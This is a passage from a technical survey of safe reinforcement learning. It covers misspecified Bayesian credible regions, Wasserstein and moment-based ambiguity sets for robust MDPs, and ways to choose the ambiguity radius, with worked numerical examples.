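with expectations under the true distribution. For large samples, the posterior has covariance $D^{-1}$, but its centre varies from one data set to the next with covariance

$$D^{-1}VD^{-1}.$$

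Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance. If the model is right, $V=D$ and the two agree. Otherwise, credible sets can be overconfident or too cautious, as Koers, Szabó and van der Vaart (2023) note in *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models*.

Suppose trials come in batches of ten that share the same weather, so all ten succeed or fail together. A learner that treats the trials as independent centres its posterior correctly, but the sandwich variance is ten times the posterior variance. Its 95% upper bound covers the true value with probability $\Phi(1.645/\sqrt{10})$, or 70%, however many batches it sees. *Reproducible Parameter Inference Using Bagged Posteriors* (2023) also stresses that one model can yield contradictory posteriors on independent data sets. In this example, the 95% intervals of two learners with separate data would fail to overlap 38% of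 the time, compared with 0.6% if the trials were independent.

The centre of a credible region can also be wrong. For example, a robot might slip with probability 0.02 on dry floors and 0.5 on wet ones, while its state doesn't record whether the floor is wet. If 10% of the data come from wet floors, the posterior settles on a slip probability of 0.068, which is the correct average for the policy that collected the data. If a new policy makes the robot drive mostly on wet floors, it will slip far more often, and correcting the region's width would not reveal this.

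Models of continuous dynamics often put a prior on whole functions. Even if such a prior rules out no function, it can produce credible regions that miss the true one however much data is collected. *Bayesian inverse problems with partial observations* (Gugushvili, van der Vaart and Yan, 2018) analyses the recovery of a function from noisy, indirect measurements. Its prior treats the function as a sum of waves with random amplitudes, and a smoother prior expects the high-frequency waves to be smaller. If the prior is less smooth than the truth, coverage, the probability that the credible region contains the true function, tends to 100% as data accumulate. If the prior is smoother than the truth, coverage tends to zero for some true functions, because the prior shrinks the high-frequency waves too much and the resulting bias eventually exceeds the width of the region. In simulations with up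 to 100,000 observations, such priors gave narrow bands that missed the true function.

### What happened to learners with different priors

*Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) tests how the prior affects safety during learning. The learner crosses a narrow bridge on a 20 by 20 grid, where each move has a 4% chance of going in a random other direction. It may take an action only if an upper bound on the risk of entering an unsafe square within two steps is below a limit. If no action qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest expected risk.

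With five actions and a risk limit of 1%, they compared three Dirichlet priors:

| Prior | Weight on the intended move (1 on each other outcome) | Episodes | Unsafe entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 1,500 | 417.9 |
| Weakly informative | 12 | 500 | 0.5 |
| Accurate and confident | 96 | 500 | 14.4 |

The uniform prior did badly because it made every action near an unsafe square look too risky. The learner then chose at random, and if nothing went wrong, the action it chose looked safest from then on. In one run it kept choosing to stay put beside an unsafe square until it slipped in. With this prior, loosening the risk limit to 33% made the learner safer, reducing unsafe entries to 54.2 in 500 episodes.

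The accurate prior led to more unsafe entries than the weak one because it correctly put the chance of slipping in any particular direction at 1%. The weak prior put it at 6.25%, and this overestimate happened to keep the learner an extra square away from danger. With the accurate prior, lowering the risk limit to 0.33% had much the same effect, with 1.1 unsafe entries and more successful crossings. In a version with nine actions, the weak prior had no real safety advantage (14.5 unsafe entries against 15.4), and its learner crossed the bridge only 17.6 times in 500 episodes. Mitta and colleagues did not test the dangerous case, a prior that underestimates the chance of slipping.

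### Can the region be repaired?

The simplest repair is to enlarge the region. If the model class is wrong, a designer can use the sandwich covariance to calculate by how much, given enough data to estimate it. If the prior is wrong, the data may provide no way to estimate the factor. After 20 clean trials, the bound from the Beta(1,99) prior would have to be 5.6 times as large to match the exact confidence limit of 0.139, but a designer who knew this would have chosen a different prior. Choosing the factor by hand is difficult for the same reason as choosing the radius of an ambiguity set.

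A learner can also adjust the size of its uncertainty set as it acts, using recent prediction errors. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proves that, with high probability, the share of steps on which the error exceeds the set's radius is at most a target level plus a tolerance and a term that shrinks with the number of steps $T$. For a target of 5% and an adjustment step of 0.05, that last term is $20/T$, which adds 20 percentage points over 100 steps and 2 over 1,000. The guarantee assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs. It also limits only how often the set is too small, so the misses could all fall at the most dangerous moments.

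Bagging computes the posterior for many resampled copies of the data and averages the results. If each copy has $c$ times as many observations as the original, Fan, Ohn and colleagues (2025), in *Variational bagging*, give the limiting covariance as

$$\tfrac1c D^{-1}+\tfrac1c D^{-1}VD^{-1}.$$

With $c=1$, the bagged posterior covariance is always larger than the sandwich covariance, so the region is conservative. If the model is correct, the variance doubles, and a 95% upper bound becomes a 99% one. *Robust Inference and Model Criticism Using Bagged Posteriors* (2019) shows that a suitable choice of $c$ gives correct coverage in the limit.

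Bagging has two weaknesses in reinforcement learning. First, the observations in a run depend on each other, and *Calibrated Generalized Bayesian Inference* (2023) says it is unclear how to apply bagging easily even to weakly dependent data. In the weather example, resampling single trials raises coverage only from 70% to 77%. Resampling whole batches raises it to 96%, but the designer has to know what the batches are. Second, bagging cannot produce failures that the data lack. Resampling 20 clean trials always gives 20 clean trials, so the bound from the Beta(1,99) prior stays at 0.025.

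A learner can guard against a wrong prior by using a set of priors instead of one. If it takes the highest upper bound over all Beta(1,$b$) priors with $b$ between 1 and 99, its coverage is at least as good as that of any single prior in the set. But the uniform prior, $b=1$, always gives the highest bound, so the designer's experience no longer helps.

Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, try to keep the benefit of a good prior and drop a bad one. Each transition has a prior interval $[\underline p,\bar p]$ and a range of strengths $[\underline n,\bar n]$, measured in imaginary trials. After $k$ occurrences in $N$ trials, the new upper bound is

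$$\frac{\bar n\,\bar p+k}{\bar n+N}\ \text{ if prior and data agree,}\qquad \frac{\underline n\,\bar p+k}{\underline n+N}\ \text{ if they conflict.}$$

There is a conflict if any outcome of the action occurs more often than its upper bound allows or less often than its lower bound requires.

Suppose the prior interval for failure is 0.001 to 0.02, with strengths from 10 to 100, and the prior interval for success is a loose 0.5 to 1. After 20 trials without a failure, the upper bound on failure is 0.017. If six of the 20 trials fail instead, the failure interval becomes 0.051 to 0.207, so the learner rejects the action that the Beta(1,99) prior would still have approved. However, the interval does not always widen. If the prior interval for success is 0.98 to 0.999, both ends conflict with the data and use the weak strength. The updated failure interval is 0.200 to 0.207, which is narrower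 than the prior interval and excludes the observed rate of 0.30.

Suilen and colleagues' method found good policies quickly in their experiments. On a chain of 30 states whose transition probabilities changed partway through, it was the only method to find the best policy both before and after the change. But its intervals have no coverage guarantee. They contain the posterior means for a range of priors, so they reflect disagreement between priors but leave out sampling error. Their width shrinks like $1/N$, while sampling error shrinks only like $1/\sqrt N$. With the paper's default prior and $p=0.12$, the upper bound covers the truth on about 80% of data sets after 1,000 trials and on 53% after 100,000. Suilen and colleagues also test intervals from Hoeffding's inequality, which are meant to have a guarantee. But the formula they use divides the width by the number of transitions, whereas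 a union bound would divide the error rate, which makes the intervals wider.

A safer way to use a set of priors is to compute a full credible bound under each prior and take the worst bound. The policy must then meet its budget under every resulting posterior, which is a distributionally robust constraint.

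## How do Wasserstein and moment-based ambiguity sets work?

Bayes' rule can turn a set of priors into an ambiguity set, but robust methods more often build the set around a single estimate. They include every distribution within some distance of that estimate, or every distribution with a similar mean and spread. The choice of distance determines which failures the set contains.

### One name for two kinds of set

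Papers use the name "distributionally robust MDP" for two different models. In the first, the ambiguity set contains kernels. Li and Shapiro (2023) use the name for this model in *Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov Decision Processes*, and it fits because each kernel is made up of next-state distributions. In the second, the kernel is random, and the ambiguity set contains probability distributions over kernels. Grand-Clément uses the name only for the second model.

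Suppose a robot slips with unknown probability $p$. A set of kernels is then a range of values for $p$, such as $0\le p\le0.1$. A set of distributions over kernels might contain every distribution of $p$ with a mean of at most 0.05, including some that give a small probability to $p=0.5$.

### Distance as the cost of moving probability

The Wasserstein distance measures how much work it takes to turn one distribution into another. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, compare it to reshaping a pile of sand, where the work depends on how much sand moves and how far. Let $d(i,j)$ be the distance between states $i$ and $j$, and let $\kappa_{ij}$ be the probability moved from $i$ to $j$. Then

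$$W_1(\bar p,p)=\min_{\kappa\ge0}\sum_{i,j}\kappa_{ij}\,d(i,j)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_j\kappa_{ij}=\bar p_i,\;\;\sum_i\kappa_{ij}=p_j.$$

For example, a warehouse robot drives past a loading dock. After its next move it will be in the aisle, at the edge of the dock, or on the ground below. The edge is 1 metre from the aisle, and the ground is 2 metres beyond the edge. The nominal kernel gives these states probabilities $\bar p=(0.8,\,0.2,\,0)$, where the last is zero because nobody has recorded a fall.

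Moving 0.1 of probability from the aisle to the edge gives a Wasserstein distance of $0.1\times1=0.1$. Moving the same amount from the aisle to the ground gives $0.1\times3=0.3$. The total variation distance is 0.1 in both cases because it depends only on how much probability moves.

### The robust update and its dual

A planner that guards against the worst kernel has to find the highest expected cost in the set for each state and action. If it chooses actions to minimize cost, its robust Bellman update is

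$$(\mathcal T v)(s)=\min_a\Big\{c(s,a)+\max_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\sum_j p_j\,\gamma v(j)\Big\}.$$

This is the earlier robust equation for a rectangular set, with cost in place of reward. Here $z_j=\gamma v(j)$ is the discounted cost that follows from next state $j$, and $\mathcal P_{s,a}$ is the Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$ around $\bar p$.

Choosing the worst $p$ in the ball amounts to choosing a transport plan $\kappa$ that costs at most $\rho$. For any such plan and any $\lambda\ge0$,

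$$\sum_{i,j}\kappa_{ij}z_j\;\le\;\lambda\rho+\sum_{i,j}\kappa_{ij}\big(z_j-\lambda d(i,j)\big)\;\le\;\lambda\rho+\sum_i\bar p_i\max_j\big[z_j-\lambda d(i,j)\big].$$

The first step adds $\lambda$ times the unused part of the radius, which cannot be negative. The second sends the probability at each $i$ to the most costly destination, after a charge of $\lambda$ per metre. Since the original problem is a linear program, the bound is exact for the best $\lambda$:

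$$\max_{W_1(\bar p,p)\le\rho}\sum_j p_jz_j=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\rho+\sum_i\bar p_i\max_j\big[z_j-\lambda d(i,j)\big]\Big\}.$$

This dual replaces a search over distributions with a search over one number.

In the dock example, suppose the later costs are 0 from the aisle, 2 from the edge and 10 from the ground, so the nominal expected cost is 0.4. With a radius of 0.3, the worst kernel moves probability where doing so adds the most cost per metre. Moving it from aisle to edge adds 2 per metre, from aisle to ground 3.33, and from edge to ground 4. The worst kernel therefore uses the whole radius to move 0.15 of probability from the edge to the ground, which gives $(0.8,\,0.05,\,0.15)$ and an expected cost of 1.6. The dual at $\lambda=4$ gives the same value, $4\times0.3+0.8\times0+0.2\times2=1.6$.

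Suppose the robot could also take a detour that costs 0.5 and keeps it in the aisle under the nominal kernel. In the worst case, probability moves from the aisle to the ground, and the total cost is $0.5+0.3\times3.33=1.5$. Planning with the nominal kernel favours the dock, which costs 0.4 compared with 0.5 for the detour, but the robust update favours the detour because its worst-case cost is 1.5, compared with 1.6 for the dock.

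If $z$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, a quick upper bound on the worst-case cost is the nominal cost plus $L\rho$. *A Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning Framework for Constrained Urban EV Dispatch* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding bound for reward. For the dock route, $L=4$ and the bound is exact at a radius of 0.3. At a radius of 0.6, the bound is 2.8 but the true worst case is 2.67, because the edge has no probability left to move.

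### Outcomes that the nominal kernel rules out

The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares probabilities state by state:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\bar p)=\sum_j p_j\log\frac{p_j}{\bar p_j}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite if $p$ gives any probability to a state where $\bar p$ gives none. The dock robot's nominal kernel gives a fall no probability, so a Kullback–Leibler ball around it excludes every kernel that allows a fall, however large the radius. The reverse divergence, with $p$ and $\bar p$ swapped, allows new outcomes. Total variation and Wasserstein balls can also include kernels that allow a fall.

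| Set around $(0.8,\,0.2,\,0)$ | Worst distribution | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler, radius 0.1 | (0.605, 0.395, 0) | 0.79 |
| Kullback–Leibler, any radius above 1.61 | (0, 1, 0) | 2.0 |
| Total variation, radius 0.15 | (0.65, 0.2, 0.15) | 1.9 |
| Wasserstein, radius 0.3 | (0.8, 0.05, 0.15) | 1.6 |
| Wasserstein, radius 0.3, ground 20 metres beyond the edge | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1.0 |

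Total variation is the Wasserstein distance for a metric that puts every pair of states 1 apart, so it treats a jump to the far end of the building as no less plausible than a slip to the edge. In a Wasserstein set, moving probability to the distant jump can use more of the radius, but the designer has to supply a metric that reflects how the system fails. In the last row of the table, the radius is the same, but the larger distance means that moving probability to a fall uses so much of it that the worst distribution leaves the fall out. A metric based on map coordinates could instead make a distance too small, such as the distance between two cells on opposite sides of a wall.

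### Sets of distributions over kernels

*Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) represents partial knowledge of the parameters' distribution with nested sets $O_1\subseteq O_2\subseteq\dots$, each with a minimum probability of containing the true parameters. For example, an engineer may be certain that an action's failure probability is at most 0.2 and at least 80% sure that it is at most 0.05. The worst distribution consistent with this puts 80% on 0.05 and 20% on 0.2, so its mean is 0.08. With a failure cost of 1 and an expected-cost budget of 0.10, the action meets the constraint, although it would violate it if the planner assumed the worst value of 0.2.

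Moment-based sets limit the mean and spread instead. Delage and Ye (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Under Moment Uncertainty with Application to Data-Driven Problems*, estimate a mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$ for an unknown vector $\xi$. Their set contains every distribution on a known range of values that satisfies

$$(\mathbb E[\xi]-\hat\mu)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbb E[\xi]-\hat\mu)\le b_1,\qquad \mathbb E\big[(\xi-\hat\mu)(\xi-\hat\mu)^\top\big]\preceq b_2\hat\Sigma.$$

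The first condition keeps the mean inside an ellipsoid. The second limits the spread around $\hat\mu$, in any direction, to at most $b_2$ times the estimated variance. Setting only an upper limit matters for computation. *Going Beyond 1st and 2nd Moment Constraints in the DRSP* (Delage, 2015) lists problems with a known range and an upper limit on the covariance as tractable, but those that fix the covariance exactly as intractable.

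In an MDP, $\xi$ can be the vector of transition probabilities. Yu and Xu's *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes* (2015) extends Xu and Mannor's model to sets of this kind, with limits on means, variances and absolute deviations. It also allows sets that don't overlap, which is useful if the parameters cluster around two different values.

### Why only the mean kernel matters

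Most of this literature makes an assumption that removes much of the extra detail. It supposes that nature draws a new kernel independently at every step and that the learner never sees the draw. Given the actions, the probability of going from $s_0$ to $s_1$ and then to $s_2$ is then

$$\mathbb E\big[P_0(s_1\mid s_0,a_0)\,P_1(s_2\mid s_1,a_1)\big]=\bar P_0(s_1\mid s_0,a_0)\,\bar P_1(s_2\mid s_1,a_1),$$

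where $\bar P_t$ is the mean of the distribution that nature draws from at step $t$. The expectation splits because $P_0$ and $P_1$ are independent. The same holds for runs of any length, so a policy's expected return and expected cost depend only on the mean kernels.

Grand-Clément uses this to reduce the whole problem to an ordinary robust MDP. Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of distributions over kernels, with the distribution for each state chosen separately, and let $\bar{\mathcal P}=\{\mathbb E_{P\sim\nu}[P]:\nu\in\mathcal V\}$ be the set of their means. If $\bar{\mathcal P}$ is convex and compact, then

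$$\sup_\pi\inf_{\nu\in\mathcal V}J_r(\pi,\nu)=\max_\pi\min_{P\in\bar{\mathcal P}}J_r(\pi,P),$$

where $J_r(\pi,\nu)$ is the expected return when nature draws each kernel from $\nu$. It makes no difference whether nature must use the same $\nu$ throughout or may change it at every step, and some policy that depends only on the current state is optimal.

With Wasserstein sets over kernels, the reduction can discard information about how much posterior samples disagree. Suppose a planner samples $N$ kernels from a posterior and includes every distribution within Wasserstein distance $\theta$ of their empirical distribution, measuring the distance between two kernels by the $L_1$ norm. For each state, the possible mean kernels are exactly those within $L_1$ distance $\theta$ of the samples' average. No mean lies further away because averaging cannot increase distance, and any mean within $\theta$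 can be reached by shifting probability between next states in whichever samples have it to shift. Fifty samples that agree closely and fifty that disagree widely therefore give the same robust MDP if their averages are the same.

### What variance information can and cannot buy

If nature redraws the kernel at every step, a limit on the kernel's variance helps only when it also restricts the mean, so it has no effect if the mean is already known. In the nested-sets example, the worst distribution of the failure probability has a mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.06. Knowing that the standard deviation is at most 0.03 lowers the worst mean to 0.065.

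A learner with epistemic uncertainty faces a fixed kernel instead. In the first section's example, a system remains in its start state with probability $X$. If nature redraws $X$ at every step from any distribution with mean 0.5, the expected cost is the 1.82 already found for the average kernel. If nature draws $X$ once, the expected cost can be as high as 5.5, when $X$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Limiting the variance to that of the uniform distribution lowers this maximum to 3.57. Variance information is therefore useful for a fixed kernel, but the earlier reduction no longer applies. Grand-Clément notes that optimizing against a kernel drawn once is intractable in general, even with only two possible kernels and known probabilities.

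Yu and Xu suggest the redrawn model as an approximation because it gives a lower bound on the return with a fixed kernel. This bound holds if an adversary picks the fixed kernel from the set of mean kernels, but it can fail if the kernel is drawn once at random, because the redrawn model can then understate the expected cost, as it does here. If a planner uses the redrawn model for epistemic uncertainty, only the range allowed for the mean kernel protects it.

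Variance matters more directly when the set describes random disturbances within a run. *A dynamic game approach to distributionally robust safety specifications for stochastic systems* (2017) limits the mean and second moment of such disturbances and maximizes the worst-case probability of staying safe. If a robot's expected next position is three standard deviations from an edge, the probability of going over is at most 10% by the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, whatever the shape of the distribution. Halving the standard deviation lowers this bound to 2.7%.

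### Computing the update

According to Yu, Dai and colleagues, in *Fast Bellman Updates for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust MDPs*, Yang introduced Wasserstein sets over kernels to this field in 2017 and used duality to write the Bellman update as a convex program. When the nominal distribution consists of finitely many sampled kernels, the program is finite and standard solvers can solve it. But value iteration must solve one for every state in every round.

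Yu and colleagues' faster method works with rewards and gives all actions in a state one shared radius. It finds the state's robust value by bisection. For each candidate value, it calculates the least transport needed to bring each action's expected reward down to that value. If the total over actions exceeds what the radius allows, the candidate is too low. Otherwise, the true value is no higher than the candidate. Each test halves the interval containing the true value, so repeated tests can reach any desired accuracy. A second bisection, over a dual variable like $\lambda$, lets the method treat each sampled kernel separately.

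With $N$ samples, $S$ states and $A$ actions, the new method's time to update one state grows roughly like $NAS\log S$. Yu and colleagues give $(NAS)^{3.5}$ for Xu and Mannor's method and $N(AS)^{2.5}\log S$ for an earlier first-order method, leaving out factors for accuracy. Doubling the number of states multiplies the time by a little over 2 for the new method, about 11 for Xu and Mannor's, and about 6 for the first-order method. In tests with 50 to 110 states, the new method was several orders of magnitude faster than the alternatives.

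For the $L_1$ version, a planner could also average the samples first and then use the algorithm from *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2018). The algorithm solves $L_1$ updates exactly in nearly linear time and was more than 1,000 times faster than a commercial solver on small problems.

Policy gradient methods, which improve a policy in small steps, face another difficulty because changing the policy can change the worst kernel. In the dock example, raising the later cost from the edge slightly above 2 leaves the worst kernel unchanged, and the robust cost rises by 0.05 for each unit of that increase. Above 3.33, the worst kernel instead moves probability from the aisle to the edge, and the robust cost rises by 0.5 per unit. The robust cost therefore has no single gradient at 3.33, where its slope jumps.

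*Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues, 2026) calculates both slopes for runs of fixed length, using Wasserstein balls around the next-state distributions. If the worst kernel is unique, the slope is the ordinary policy gradient with that kernel held fixed. If several kernels tie, the slope in a given direction is the smallest or largest among them, and for finite problems a linear program identifies the ties. The algorithm never makes the policy worse, but it may stop at one that is only locally optimal. In small test problems, its policies closely matched those from exact dynamic programming. The method maximizes return and has no separate cost limit.

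### Dispatching electric taxis

Nguyen and colleagues apply a Wasserstein method to a problem with hard limits. In a simulator built from New York taxi records, their controller assigns trips to 1,000 electric vehicles, moves idle ones and schedules charging, while total charging power must stay below 7,000 kW. Demand and travel times determine how the system moves from state to state, and the ambiguity set contains distributions of both within distance 0.3 of the recorded ones. This distance accounts for the city's layout, so a change in demand spread smoothly over neighbouring areas counts as smaller than scattered changes.

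The controller made a net profit of \$1.22 million on seven days held out from training. The four alternatives, one simple rule and three standard learning algorithms, made between \$0.58 million and \$0.70 million. Removing one component at a time shows where the difference came from:

| Version | Net profit | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | \$1.22 million | 7.0 days |
| Without Wasserstein robustness | \$1.18 million | 5.7 days |
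| With a metric that ignores the city's layout | \$1.14 million | 6.0 days |
| Without the projection onto feasible actions | \$0.66 million | 1.0 day |

Wasserstein robustness increased profit by about 3% and training time by 21%. With the metric that ignored the layout, profit was lower than with no robustness, so the choice of metric mattered as much as whether to use robustness. The test days came from the same data set as the training days, so this is a weak test of protection against changed conditions.

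Most of the gain came from the projection, an optimization program that replaces the policy's proposed actions with similar ones that satisfy every limit, including the power limit. Charging peaked at 6,999 kW with the full method and at 14,465 kW with a standard learner that had no projection. The projection can enforce the power limit because the controller sets the charging power itself and can check the total before acting. The controller cannot check an expected cost this way when that cost depends on an unknown kernel.

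## What happens when the radius is wrong?

The electric-taxi controller guarded against changes in demand and travel times up to a distance of 0.3. A designer has to choose such a radius without knowing how far the true kernel is from the nominal one. Let $\mathcal P_\varepsilon$ be the ambiguity set with radius $\varepsilon$. The certified cost of a policy is its highest expected cost over this set:

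$$\hat J_\varepsilon(\pi)=\max_{P\in\mathcal P_\varepsilon}J_c(\pi,P).$$

The certified cost is the maximum cost over all kernels in the set, so it is an upper bound on the true cost if the set contains the true kernel. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) states the same condition for its Wasserstein sets, which protect against sampling error and moderate shifts whenever the deployment distribution lies in the ball.

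A radius of zero gives very little protection. In *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces*, Ramani (2026) constructs a small MDP in which the planner treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. The probability that the cost it computes is an upper bound on the true cost of its policy is exactly 50% for every odd number of samples, and at most 75% for any number of samples.

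### When the true kernel is outside the set

A radius that is slightly too small does limited damage if the cost changes smoothly from state to state. Suppose the set is a Wasserstein ball around the nominal kernel $\bar P$ for each state and action, and the true kernel $P^\star$ is at most a distance $D>\varepsilon$ from $\bar P$ everywhere. Consider the mixture

$$P_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\bar P+\lambda P^\star,\qquad \lambda=\varepsilon/D.$$

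Turning $\bar P$ into $P_\lambda$ takes a fraction $\lambda$ of the transport needed to reach $P^\star$. The distance from $\bar P$ to $P_\lambda$ is therefore at most $\lambda D=\varepsilon$, so $P_\lambda$ is in the set. The distance from $P_\lambda$ to $P^\star$ is at most $D-\varepsilon$.

Let $\hat V(s)$ be the certified cost when the policy starts in state $s$, and suppose it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. By a duality theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein, the averages of such a function under two distributions differ by at most $L$ times their Wasserstein distance. Therefore

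$$\sum_j P^\star(j\mid s,a)\hat V(j)\;\le\;\sum_j P_\lambda(j\mid s,a)\hat V(j)+L(D-\varepsilon)\;\le\;\max_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\sum_j p_j\hat V(j)+L(D-\varepsilon).$$

Each step under the true kernel can thus add at most $\gamma L(D-\varepsilon)$ to the cost that the certificate allows for. Summing over the discounted run gives

$$J_c(\pi,P^\star)\;\le\;\hat J_\varepsilon(\pi)+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}(D-\varepsilon).$$

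With $\gamma=0.95$ and $L=1$, a radius that is 0.01 too small can let the true cost exceed the certified cost by up to 0.19. This bound can be exact. Suppose a vehicle steers back to the centre of its lane at every step, wind then pushes it sideways, and each metre from the centre costs 1 per step. The nominal kernel has no wind, the designer allows for an average push of 0.05 metres, and the true average is 0.06. If the vehicle starts in the centre, the certified cost is 0.95 and the true cost is 1.14, so with a budget of 1 it passes the check but exceeds the budget.

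The planner can compute $L$ from $\hat V$, and $L$ may be much larger than 1. If the vehicle never corrected its position, every push would affect all later steps, $L$ would be 20, and the same shortfall would add 3.8. Sudden changes in cost can make $L$ even larger. If 0.1 metres separate a position with almost no later cost from a permanent failure that costs 1 per step, $L$ is about 200 and the bound on the excess is 38, although the total cost cannot exceed 20. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) derives a similar bound for the error of a learned model, and for this reason calls the Lipschitz assumption (that $L$ is finite) indispensable.

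The bound is also pessimistic if the true kernel is outside the set in only a few places, because only the states and actions that the policy visits under that kernel contribute to the excess. If the shortfall of 0.01 affects a tenth of the discounted visits, the excess is at most 0.019.

### Radii with a coverage guarantee

A concentration bound limits how far observed frequencies are likely to be from the true probabilities, and so provides a radius with coverage. For a finite number of states, the usual choice is the $L_1$ bound of Weissman and colleagues from the first section. With 50 states, 5 actions, 100 visits to each state-action pair and 95% confidence overall, the radius is

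$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{100}\log\frac{250\cdot2^{50}}{0.05}}=0.93.$$

The worst-case kernel can therefore move 0.46 of the probability to the next state with the highest cost. The planner must allow for a 46% chance of a particular failure even if it never occurred in 100 visits. At the same confidence level, an exact binomial upper bound on that one probability would be 8.2%. Reducing the radius to 0.1 takes about 8,600 visits to each state-action pair, or 2.2 million in total.

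The wide set has an advantage, since Petrik and Russel show that its bounds hold for all policies at once. But Behzadian and colleagues, who extend the $L_1$ bound to weighted distances, say that such bounds are generally useful only with many samples. On RiverSwim, their unweighted set guaranteed a return 80% below the return predicted by the nominal kernel. Grand-Clément notes that a designer can adjust the radius to how often each transition was observed, which at least avoids penalizing well-tested actions for a lack of data elsewhere.

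For continuous quantities, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, use the radius

$$\varepsilon_n=\left(\frac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2\,n}\right)^{1/\max(m,2)},$$

where $n$ is the number of independent samples, $m$ is the number of dimensions and $\beta$ is the permitted rate of failure. The formula applies once $n$ is large enough, and two dimensions need an extra logarithmic factor. In one dimension, halving the radius takes four times as much data. In six dimensions it takes 64 times as much. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on how quickly the tails of the unknown distribution fall off, so even this radius requires some knowledge from outside the data.

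Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out that a Kullback–Leibler ball around the recorded samples excludes every continuous distribution. If the data come from a continuous distribution, the ball therefore never contains it, however large the radius.

Ramani applies the Wasserstein formula to systems whose next state is a known function of the state, the action and a random disturbance, so every step gives a sample from the same unknown distribution. Without this structure, a learner needs separate samples for each state and action. Even with it, doubling the horizon in six dimensions can multiply the number of samples that Ramani's bound requires by about 4,000.

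### Covering the costs instead of the kernel

The slow rate comes from requiring the ball to contain the true distribution. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) stresses that this requirement is sufficient but not necessary. A planner only needs the certified cost to exceed the true cost, which can happen even when the true distribution is outside the ball.

Suppose only one cost function matters, with slope at most $L$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the worst case reaches this maximum slope, the highest average cost within a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ is $L\varepsilon$ above the sample average. The sampling error of the average is about $\sigma/\sqrt n$ in any number of dimensions, so a radius of $1.645\,\sigma/(L\sqrt n)$ is enough for roughly 95% confidence, and halving the radius takes four times as much data.

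Gao (2020) proves a general version in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*. With a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$, ignoring logarithms, the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the true loss for all candidate decisions at once, apart from a remainder of order $1/n$. Earlier results at this rate either held only in the limit of large samples (Blanchet and colleagues) or required a linear structure (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues).

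Gao's theorem covers a single decision. In a robust MDP, the function to protect is $\hat V$, which the planner computes from the same data. A designer who wants to use the smaller radius must therefore show that it protects every value function the planner might produce. The required radius depends on how varied these functions are, so some of the advantage of the smaller radius may be lost.

### Tuning the radius on held-out data

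Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn consider their formula too conservative for practical use and recommend calibrating the radius on the data. In cross-validation, the designer repeatedly sets aside part of the data, computes policies at several radii from the rest, and keeps the radius whose policy performs best on the part set aside.

In their tests on simulated portfolios of ten assets, true performance first improved and then worsened as the radius grew. The share of data sets on which the certificate held rose steeply toward 100% near the radius where performance peaked. A radius tuned for performance may therefore be slightly too small to be reliable, a risk they warn about. The coverage theorem also doesn't apply to a tuned radius, because it assumes the radius was fixed before anyone saw the data.

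Rare failures make the problem worse. In the running example, an action has not failed in 20 trials and the budget is 0.10. If the designer sets aside four of those trials, they contain no failures, so a radius of zero looks as safe as any other and permits the action. A learner with a zero radius trusts the observed failure rate. It would approve an action with a true failure probability of 0.12 in 56% of repeated sets of 20 trials.

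Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn also tune for reliability directly. They resample the data 50 times, compute a certificate from each resample, and compare it with the cost on the observations left out. They then choose the smallest radius at which the certificate is at least as high as that cost in, say, 90% of the resamples. In their simulations the certificates were more reliable than the target, but no theorem guarantees this. As with bagging, resampling 20 clean trials never produces a failure, so the method returns zero.

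Data from related tasks can help set the radius. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) trains a model to predict the radius that a task needs, then adds a margin based on the model's errors on other tasks. For 95% coverage, the method needs at least 19 of these calibration tasks, because the margin is infinite with fewer. It also assumes that the new task is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that any of them was equally likely to be the new one. This assumption may not hold, because past tasks can be unrepresentative, just as a prior can.

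### Radii that are too large

If the radius is too large, the certificate remains valid but the policy gets worse. In the portfolio experiment, a very large radius led to equal investments in all ten assets, regardless of the data.

Neufeld and Sester (2023), in *Bounding the Difference between the Values of Robust and Non-Robust Markov Decision Problems*, bound the loss when the true kernel is in the Wasserstein ball. The optimal return exceeds the robust return by at most

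$$\frac{2L_r(1+\gamma)}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma L_P)}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $L_r$ is the steepest slope of the reward and $L_P<1/\gamma$ limits how quickly the next-state distribution changes with the state and action. The loss grows at most linearly with the radius, and the number of dimensions doesn't matter. With $\gamma=0.95$, $L_r=1$ and $L_P=0$, a radius of 0.01 costs at most 0.78.

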